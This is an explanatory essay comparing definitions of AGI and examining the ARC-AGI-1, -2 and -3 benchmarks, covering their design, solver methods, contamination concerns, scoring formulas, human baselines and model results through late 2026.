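Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats learning as one of ten mental faculties, which include perception, memory and reasoning. It proposes giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would form a profile showing what percentage of people a system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues have so far published only hypothetical profiles, and they list learning among the faculties that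 still lack good tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To score a system, the paper divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and specifies narrower tasks within each one. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's work and rests on a century of statistical analysis of human test results. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time.

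| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

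Knowledge, literacy and mathematics accounted for 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. The test that comes closest to measuring the ability to gain a new skill is worth one point. GPT-5 scored zero on this test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. Under this scheme, a system could score 90 without being able to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem, which they call "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

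A test designed for people also may not measure the same thing in a machine, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. For example, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Their low scores on the pictures were probably due more to poor vision than to poor reasoning.

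GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current systems. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Khoja, a co-author of the paper, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote, in a note on his article with Hiscott, that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

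Chollet would leave abilities such as reading and writing out of a test for AI. He argues that a system that can gain skills efficiently in a field should have no trouble developing that field's particular skills. This is reasonable if the system has time to learn, but a hospital that needs a diagnosis today needs someone who already knows medicine, however quickly a brilliant student could learn it.

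### An expert, a forgetful learner and a reader

Three hypothetical cases show further differences between the definitions. Anna is a world-class physician who can no longer learn anything. Ben masters any new game in an afternoon but forgets it by the next morning. Clara and Dan learn equally well, but Clara has read a whole library and Dan has not.

| Case | Reward across environments | Efficiency at gaining skill | Economically valuable work | List of ten abilities |
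|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | High if its list is long enough | About zero | Qualifies if its list covers most work | High if its list covers the tests |
| Anna | Low outside medicine | About zero | Too narrow to qualify | Good at knowledge, zero for storing memories |
| Ben | Lower where success takes longer than a day | No penalty if the test is the same day | Fails at jobs that build on earlier work | Loses points for storing memories |
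| Clara, compared with Dan | Usually higher | Equal or lower | Higher | Higher for knowledge |

Most people would call Anna intelligent, which counts against any definition based only on learning. One reason is that her expertise shows how well she once learned. Another is that she may still be able to reason from what she knows to diagnose a combination of symptoms that nobody has described before. In that case she can cope with new situations, even though she retains nothing from them. If she could only match patients to textbook cases, she would be more like Block's machine, and fewer people would call her intelligent. Khoja and Hiscott see the models of 2025 as similar to Anna, "frozen" after training. But the models could use new information within a single session.

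Ben does surprisingly well by Chollet's formula, which tests each skill as soon as training ends and then returns the learner to the same starting state. Burnell and colleagues would count his problem as a failure of memory rather than learning, since he acquired the skill before he lost it. The blog post *Continual Learning* is harsher, saying that a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks the most basic foundation of intelligence.

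The answer depends partly on how quickly Ben forgets. If he forgot each example before seeing the next, he couldn't learn at all, but if he remembered things for a month, he could do many jobs. It also depends on what he forgets. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, learning a skill by practice can be separate from learning facts, so Ben might forget the lesson and still know how to play. If intelligence includes *using* new skills to reach goals, a skill has to last at least until he needs it.

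Ben could also write instructions for himself, like the woman with the coffee card. Hendrycks and colleagues describe something similar in AI models, which make up for missing long-term memory by taking in huge amounts of text at the start of a task. They call this a "capability contortion" and think it fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

Clara and Dan are a difficult case for both views. Most people would say that they are equally intelligent and that Clara is more knowledgeable. But under definitions based on performance, Clara is usually more intelligent. Under Chollet's formula, they are equal only if the tester chooses tasks where her reading doesn't help.

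### Vast knowledge or fast learning

Suppose a company has a job with 100 kinds of task and can choose between two systems. The first can do 90 of them and learns one new kind a month. The second can do 10 and learns ten a month. If the tasks never change, the second system overtakes the first in the ninth month, when it can do 100 kinds and the first can do 99, so the company should choose the first for a six-month contract.

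Now suppose that each month five of the 100 kinds, chosen at random, are replaced by kinds that are new to both systems. The first system loses about 4.5 of its 90 skills in the first month and gains only one. Its total falls towards 20, where monthly losses and gains balance. The second system overtakes it in the eighth month and eventually keeps up with the whole job.

A test on the first day would strongly favour the first system in both cases. To tell which will be more useful in the long run, the company also needs to know how fast each one learns and how fast the work will change. Few jobs stay the same for years, so a standard based on paid work includes some learning if the work lasts long enough.

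### Whether knowledge speeds up learning

This comparison treats knowledge and speed of learning as independent, and Chollet also thinks they can vary separately. His simple game player, for example, gets better with every situation it records, but its method of generalizing never improves.

However, that learner stores only individual cases. A library also contains general ideas, such as how to run an experiment or how to break a hard problem into parts, and these can help with subjects that none of its books mention. A reader who has learned to change one thing at a time will probably understand an unfamiliar espresso machine sooner, even though she knows no more about coffee, because she learns more from each attempt.

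This is different from reading the machine's manual, which supplies part of the answer. Chollet's formula could in principle separate the two, because a manual adds to her priors, while better study methods reduce the experience she wastes. In practice, one book often does both. Someone who reads about steam engines learns both facts that apply to the espresso machine and a way of thinking about valves and pressure.

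Hendrycks and colleagues' scores suggest that broad knowledge isn't enough for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning. GPT-5 scored only one point higher for knowledge but seven points higher for reasoning. These are only two models, though, and they differed in many other ways.

Language models also provide evidence that knowledge and learning are connected. Training on enormous amounts of text gave them both facts and some ability to learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues report that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited this ability in 2023 as one reason to call the best models AGIs already. Training data can therefore produce some ability to learn as well as skill at known tasks, which is a stronger objection to Chollet's second premise than the example of Spanish and Italian. Chollet wrote in 2019 that methods derived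 from deep learning might turn out to generalize more strongly, but that high skill alone would not prove it.

A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of one learner and give only one of them the library. Both would then practise tasks for which the books contain no relevant facts. If the copy that had read the library needed fewer examples than the other, wide knowledge would have made it a better learner.

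## Testing with puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of 1,000 grid puzzles that Chollet published with his definition and originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In it, people and machines try to gain new skills from roughly the same starting knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format.

### How the definition shaped the puzzles

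Since nobody can calculate the terms of Chollet's formula, he tried to control them through the design of the puzzles.

To control priors, he limited the knowledge that the puzzles require to **Core Knowledge**, the basic assumptions that some developmental psychologists think infants are born with. It has four systems:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, go on existing when something hides them, and can push one another on contact.
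- **Agents.** Some things have goals and act to reach them.
- **Number.** Small collections have a size, and one can be larger than another.
- **Space.** Shapes have positions and symmetries, and one shape can be inside another.

The puzzles contain no words, so a person who has never been to school should be at little disadvantage.

The solver's experience with each puzzle usually consists of about three worked examples. A neural network normally needs far more to learn a rule from scratch.

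To keep the puzzles novel, Chollet gave each one its own rule and published only 800 of the 1,000. The other 200 are new to both a system and its developers, as developer-aware generalization requires. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and keeps two hidden sets. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because it has to send them the puzzles over the internet. It uses a "private" set for competition entries that run offline.

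The tests are limited to puzzles that people can solve without training. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, more than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that people could solve every one. Each puzzle was solved by some testers, but not necessarily by all of them. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

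An answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell has the right colour. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allow a solver to submit two answers for each test grid. The final score is the share of test grids solved. Unlike Chollet's formula, it does not account for what a system knew or practised beforehand.

### One puzzle from examples to answer

One published ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has five example pairs. In each pair, the first grid is three cells by three and the second is nine by nine.

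In one pair, the small grid is black except for yellow cells in the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row. The large grid divides into nine three-by-three blocks. The blocks in the same three positions each contain a copy of the small grid, and the other six are black.

The large grid can be made by replacing every coloured cell in the small grid with a copy of the whole small grid, and every black cell with a black block. A solver might first guess that the large grid is the small one at three times the size, but the black gaps in those three blocks rule this out, since enlarged cells would be solid yellow. The replacement rule also fits another pair, where the small grid has red cells at the right of the middle row and in both bottom corners, and the copies appear in exactly those positions.

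The test grid has six orange cells, which fill the left column, the top two cells of the right column and the middle of the bottom row. The answer therefore contains six copies of the grid, with 36 orange cells out of 81. There are $10^{81}$ ways to fill a nine-by-nine grid with ten colours, so nobody will get it right by random guessing.

### Program search

The competition website Kaggle hosted the first ARC contest in 2020, with 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. In this method, engineers write a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, recolouring an object or cropping the picture to one shape. For each puzzle, the program tries combinations of operations until one combination turns the first grid of every example into the second. It then applies that combination to the test grid.

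The search grows quickly as the sequences get longer. A library of 100 operations gives a million sequences of three operations and ten billion sequences of five. Even so, this kind of search was the leading method for three years, while language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

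Program search needs very little experience, only the examples in the puzzle. But engineers supply its operations, presumably after studying the published puzzles, and the program never invents new ones. In Chollet's terms, much of its success comes from priors. ARC Prize also acknowledged that basic enumeration of this kind could have reached up to 50%. This suggests a flaw in the test, because about half of the rules were short enough to find by brute force.

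### Training during the test

A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with a score of 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win a prize because it didn't publish its solution. Both scores were far above the earlier record of about 34%. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) credits methods that let a model adapt during the test.

The main new method was **test-time training**. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. With test-time training, the solver adjusts them for each new puzzle by training on that puzzle's examples. Three examples are too few, so it makes variants by rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping the colours. A grid has eight orientations, and there are more than three million ways to reassign ten colours. The ARChitects say their solver then searched through all the answers to which the adjusted model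 assigned a reasonably high probability and picked the most probable one.

This is closer to learning than program search is, because the system changes in response to each puzzle. The variants don't count as additional experience in Chollet's formula, since a program can compute them from the original examples. But they do depend on a prior the engineers supplied, that a rule still makes sense when all the grids are rotated or recoloured. The team also trained its model on ARC puzzles before the test, so part of the score came from practice.

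### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High-compute | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer ones. The gain was about 1.6 percentage points per doubling of computing. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

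Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier language models could only fetch and apply stored patterns, while o3 could combine them into a new procedure for a new puzzle. He suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as earlier solvers had searched through combinations of operations, but he acknowledged that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not published how the model worked.

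The comparison with GPT-4o partly supports him. GPT-4o was also trained on an enormous amount of text, and most ARC puzzles had been public for years, yet it solved almost none of the hidden ones, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough to solve them.

But OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. People don't need such training to take the test. Chollet's formula also ignores the amount of computing used, so it would rate the high-compute setting as more intelligent just because that setting made more attempts.

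### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 leaves out the earlier puzzles that brute-force search could solve, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. A solver may have to apply several steps in order, or work out that a shape in the grid stands for something else, such as the colour to use.

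ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new test. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* reported that it scored 3%. Some of the drop may be because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the preview. But untrained people could still solve the puzzles, so o3 had succeeded on the first test without having the general ability that test was meant to measure.

The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. Its makers, an NVIDIA team called NVARC, generated artificial puzzles, trained a four-billion-parameter model on them, and then applied test-time training. This is a fairly clear case of gaining skill through training data made for the task, although the team did it at low cost and the model still had to adapt to each hidden puzzle.

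Others built software around commercial models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by the company Poetiq that has a model write a program for each puzzle. The system runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this kind of process a "refinement loop" and describes it as that year's main theme. This is a reasonable way to learn from a few examples, since a person would also test a guess against them and revise it. But engineers designed the loop, so they deserve some of the credit for the results.

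Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94.2% and 93.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, all four November models tested by these companies scored 98.5%, so that test no longer separates the best models.

Solvers that ran offline, without access to commercial models over the internet, also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 4, 2026 results, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for a bonus prize. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

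This removes the objection that a high score requires enormous spending during the test. However, the budget covers only the test, so a team may spend any amount on training beforehand, and an offline system can still use the results of that training. A score of 91.25% under these rules is therefore strong evidence that a system solves problems cheaply, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

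### Small and cheap solvers

Some researchers have tried to solve the puzzles without large models trained on much of the web. This makes it easier to see where the skill comes from.

| Solver | What it starts with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters, trained from scratch | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified version of the same model | Trained from scratch | 50.0% | 8.3% |
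| Vakde's small transformer | Trained from scratch | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers, no neural network | – | 13.3% |
| Unnamed model reported by Faisal | 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | – | 35.7% |

The Tiny Recursive Model improves its answer by passing it through the same small network repeatedly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) obtained slightly better results by simplifying the model. Both versions went through their training puzzles 100,000 times, though Chollet's formula counts only what was still new to the network.

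In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a network in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, with the whole run costing 67 cents. The network learns from the published training puzzles and from the examples in the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. Vakde says that every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set, which helps explain how such a small system does so well on ARC-AGI-1.

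Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. It costs $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what NVARC's system cost. Combining the two systems raised the score to 31.53%, so AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that NVARC's network cannot. AlexNot needs almost no experience, but people wrote its pattern-matchers to reflect Core Knowledge. Chollet would count these as priors, which the test allows because people have them too.

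The model with 76 million parameters did better than the 2025 winner, which has about fifty times as many, so size is evidently not the most important factor here. A small model can also practise on millions of puzzles, so how efficiently the model learned depends on how many puzzles its makers trained it on.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) objects that solvers trained on ARC puzzles are "effectively ingesting the benchmark's distribution into their weights", meaning that they learn what ARC puzzles are generally like and can do nothing else. This is true, but a person also brings years of experience with shapes and objects to the test. A network trained on about a thousand puzzles has to learn what an object is from those puzzles, so it may have learned more efficiently than its score suggests.

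### Practising on millions of puzzles

Keeping puzzles hidden prevents developers from copying the answers, but it doesn't prevent them from making similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a company could exploit this. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The company then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles. If these cover the possible puzzles densely enough, nearly every hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has already practised, leaving it little to work out during the test.

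The foundation believes that this has happened with both tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store each colour as a digit, and the prompt gave the model only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, correctly matching the digits to ARC's colours.

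This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC puzzles or discussions of them. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on millions of generated puzzles, because the colour code is public and a model could learn it from any web page with a program for drawing the puzzles. It also doesn't suggest that the hidden puzzles leaked.

The paper also reports that, as of March 2026, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Reading about the puzzles is therefore not enough. Either reasoning during the test helps models solve them, or the practice takes place when companies train models to reason, or both. We can't determine from a score how much each contributed.

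Early in the paper, the foundation writes that no "previously learned heuristics help in solving ARC-AGI-1", but its account of dense practice implies that they help if there are enough of them. Chollet's formula would count this practice as higher priors and lower generalization difficulty. The published score shows neither, so the foundation now recommends that hidden tasks differ in kind from anything public.

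### Whether models find the intended rule

A solver can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. By 2025, AI models had passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-1, which was 64% on the public evaluation set. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute wanted to know whether the models were using the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), they gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked for a written rule as well as an answer.

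The models received the puzzles either as digits or as pictures. People had earlier attempted the same puzzles as pictures. The table shows how often the models, set to medium reasoning effort, and the people found the correct grid in a single try.

| Solver | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
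| People | – | 73.0% | – |

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the least frequent digits, sorted them, and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the correct answer.

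The two rules can give different answers. In a hypothetical row with the colours 2, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

Beger and colleagues found that the models captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did, so accuracy on digits made the models' grasp of the concepts look better than it was. With pictures, accuracy made their grasp look worse than it was, because many of their rules were right but the models failed to produce the correct grid, often because they misjudged its size.

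The written rules seem to reflect fairly well what the models did, since they matched the answers in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The comparison with people is less reliable, because the earlier study collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved correctly, and people never saw the digits. Sorting colours by number is strange to someone looking at a picture but quite natural for a system that receives the puzzle as numbers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the format rather than from a weaker capacity for abstraction.

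Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made it harder to succeed with an accidental rule. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and gave each puzzle ten test grids. The best of the open-weight models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It did well on puzzles about finding the centre (83%) and badly on puzzles about counting (33%). Every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

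If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed on every grid, a score of 63.5% on single grids would mean that it solved all ten in 63.5% of puzzles. If its chance of success were the same on every grid and independent of the others, it would solve all ten in about 1%. The actual result lies in between. The models often find a rule that works for only some grids, or find the right rule but make mistakes in applying it. These models are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current systems may well be more consistent.

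Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. The representations formed clear groups, mostly based on what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. Two puzzles that involved moving objects were often close together even when only one was about "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form general ideas that carry over between puzzles, though these differ from the ideas people designed the puzzles around.

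## Testing with games that give no instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. Every earlier puzzle came with worked examples, so the solver never had to look for information or decide what to aim at. Players of these games get no examples or instructions, and must find out by playing how each game works and what counts as winning.

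### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some or all of the same actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Every game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers relied on Core Knowledge alone and left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

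In an invented game of this kind, the screen shows a white square, a red block and a gap in a grey wall. The player tries the keys and sees that they move the white square. When the square bumps into the red block, the block slides one cell. The block is exactly the size of the gap, so the player guesses that filling the gap will complete the level, moves the square around the block and pushes the block into the gap.

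The foundation divides such play into four components, which correspond closely to the parts of the definition of intelligence:

- **Exploration** is acting in order to get information, as when the player tries the keys. It is how an agent copes with unknown conditions, and it produces the experience that Chollet's formula counts.
- **Modelling** is turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next, such as "bumping into the block moves it". This is the main part of gaining a skill.
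- **Goal-setting** is working out which future state to aim for.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a series of moves that leads to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens. This is the use of a skill to reach a goal.

### Working out the goal

Players do know that they have a goal. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the human testers got the same information. The prompt doesn't explain what winning consists of. The clearest sign of success is that the next level appears when the player completes the current one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?* (2026) explains that an attempt can also end in defeat. In Legg and Hutter's terms, nearly every move in these environments brings no reward.

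The goal is least clear on the first level, because players who reach later levels have already seen an example of success. Some players may complete the first level by luck. In one public game, a player who presses keys at random completes it one time in 355.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as a cornerstone of autonomy that draws on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". In the games, though, the player infers a goal rather than choosing one, because the designers fixed each game's win condition in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas complained that the standard definition takes goals for granted, and their complaint applies to this test too.

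An examiner also can't tell from a low score whether an agent misunderstood the goal or understood it and couldn't reach it. Legg and Hutter accepted the same drawback when they chose rewards over instructions. With ARC-AGI-3, the examiner can at least look at the replays. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and the reasoning the models had written before each move.

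### Keeping the games new

Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for commercial models, and 55 are private, for the competition. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty to practise on and imitate. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so studying the public games should help very little.

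Some evidence suggests that the two sets differ as intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who won third place in the competition's first round of prizes, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official ranking, according to ARC Prize's announcement of the winners.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others, and they checked this using program length. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. Taken literally, this rule is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, and even two identical games would only just reach the 50% mark. The rule can catch more than that only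 because people write programs that are longer than necessary.

As another check, each level after the tutorial had to stay unbeaten through a million random moves. This was a sensible precaution because the two best entries in a preview contest in the summer of 2025 had explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58%.

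A company could still invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation says its official scores are for systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

### From moves to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level the agent completes, the examiner divides a human baseline $h$ by the number of actions $a$ that the agent took, and squares the result:

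$$S_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. If the ratio of baseline moves to the agent's moves weren't squared, they would get 50% and 10%, which the foundation considered too generous to trial and error. Restarting a level counts as a move, so an agent can't erase its mistakes by starting over.

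Later levels count for more, because they are harder and luck plays less part in them. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all games. In an invented game with five levels, an agent completes four:

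| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | | **5.5** |

The agent scores 5.5/15, or about 37%. The levels it completed carry only 10 of the 15 points, so it couldn't have scored more than about 67% however fast it had been. It lost more points by failing the last level than by playing slowly on the second and fourth.

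The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of about 1.32, but the text beside the formula gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current scoring rules also cap a level's score at 1.15, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

An agent can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level, because it can earn more than 100% on some levels. In the example, an agent with the maximum on the first four levels would have 11.5 points and need only 3.5 of the 5 points for the last level. It could take 47 moves on that level, against a baseline of 40, and still score 100% on the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, which is therefore slightly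 wrong.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But stopping the agent also prevents it from playing the later levels, which penalizes agents that are slow to grasp something but play well afterwards. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on every level except level 2, where it needs six times as many moves before it understands the game. It would score 87% if the foundation let it continue and 7% if not.

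### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco who had no special training. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt per game. At least ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if two or more completed every level.

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. Until April 14, 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves, and the cap was 100%. The foundation changed both because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, and because one weak level could spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The change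 raised scores by about half a percentage point, so earlier and later scores are still comparable.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In its data for the public games, all 10 testers finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

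The entry rule also lets through games that most people can't finish. If each person has a 20% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten finish it is about 62%. In such a game, the baseline for the last level, which has the greatest weight, may come from only two people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI stands to benefit from a low figure, but the foundation's completion data make this one believable. Scoring 100% requires finishing every game at the pace of the median successful player, which few people would do.

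People might do better if they tried harder. Testers could spend 20 minutes or more on a game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many testers probably gave up. The average fairly reflects what paid volunteers did in one session, but it may underestimate what they could have learned.

### What counting moves leaves out

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper mentions several resources that an intelligent system should save, including data, time, computing and risk, and uses the number of moves to stand for all of them. Moves represent data fairly well, because each one shows the player something about the game. They also represent risk to some extent, since an agent that loses through a mistake has to replay the level.

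The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count reasoning, the use of software tools or retries inside the model, so an agent that considers a million possible sequences of moves before each move can score the same as one that sees the answer at once. This agrees with Chollet's formula, which counts experience and ignores computation, but conflicts with Wang's view that an intelligent system has to manage with limited time.

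The score also combines two abilities: exploring to learn how a level works, and planning how to complete it. One player might spend 30 moves learning and 10 completing the level, while another spends 10 learning and 30 completing it. Both use 40 moves, though the second explores much better and plans much worse. The foundation estimates the fewest moves that someone who already understood a game would need. Subtracting that number from the moves used in the best first attempt gives a rough estimate of how many went into learning the game, but the official score doesn't use it.

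The money spent on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives some idea of the missing costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results on the semi-private games for each setting of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
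| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Even the cheapest of these runs cost about $475 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester before bonuses. Surprisingly, the setting with the most reasoning cost the least, probably because each turn adds to the cost and a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. If so, using fewer moves also reduced computation in this case, as the foundation had assumed. It is unclear from the table why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

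### Scores on the standard setup

In the standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, and it can carry forward whatever notes it writes for itself. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

| Model | Released or tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
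| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
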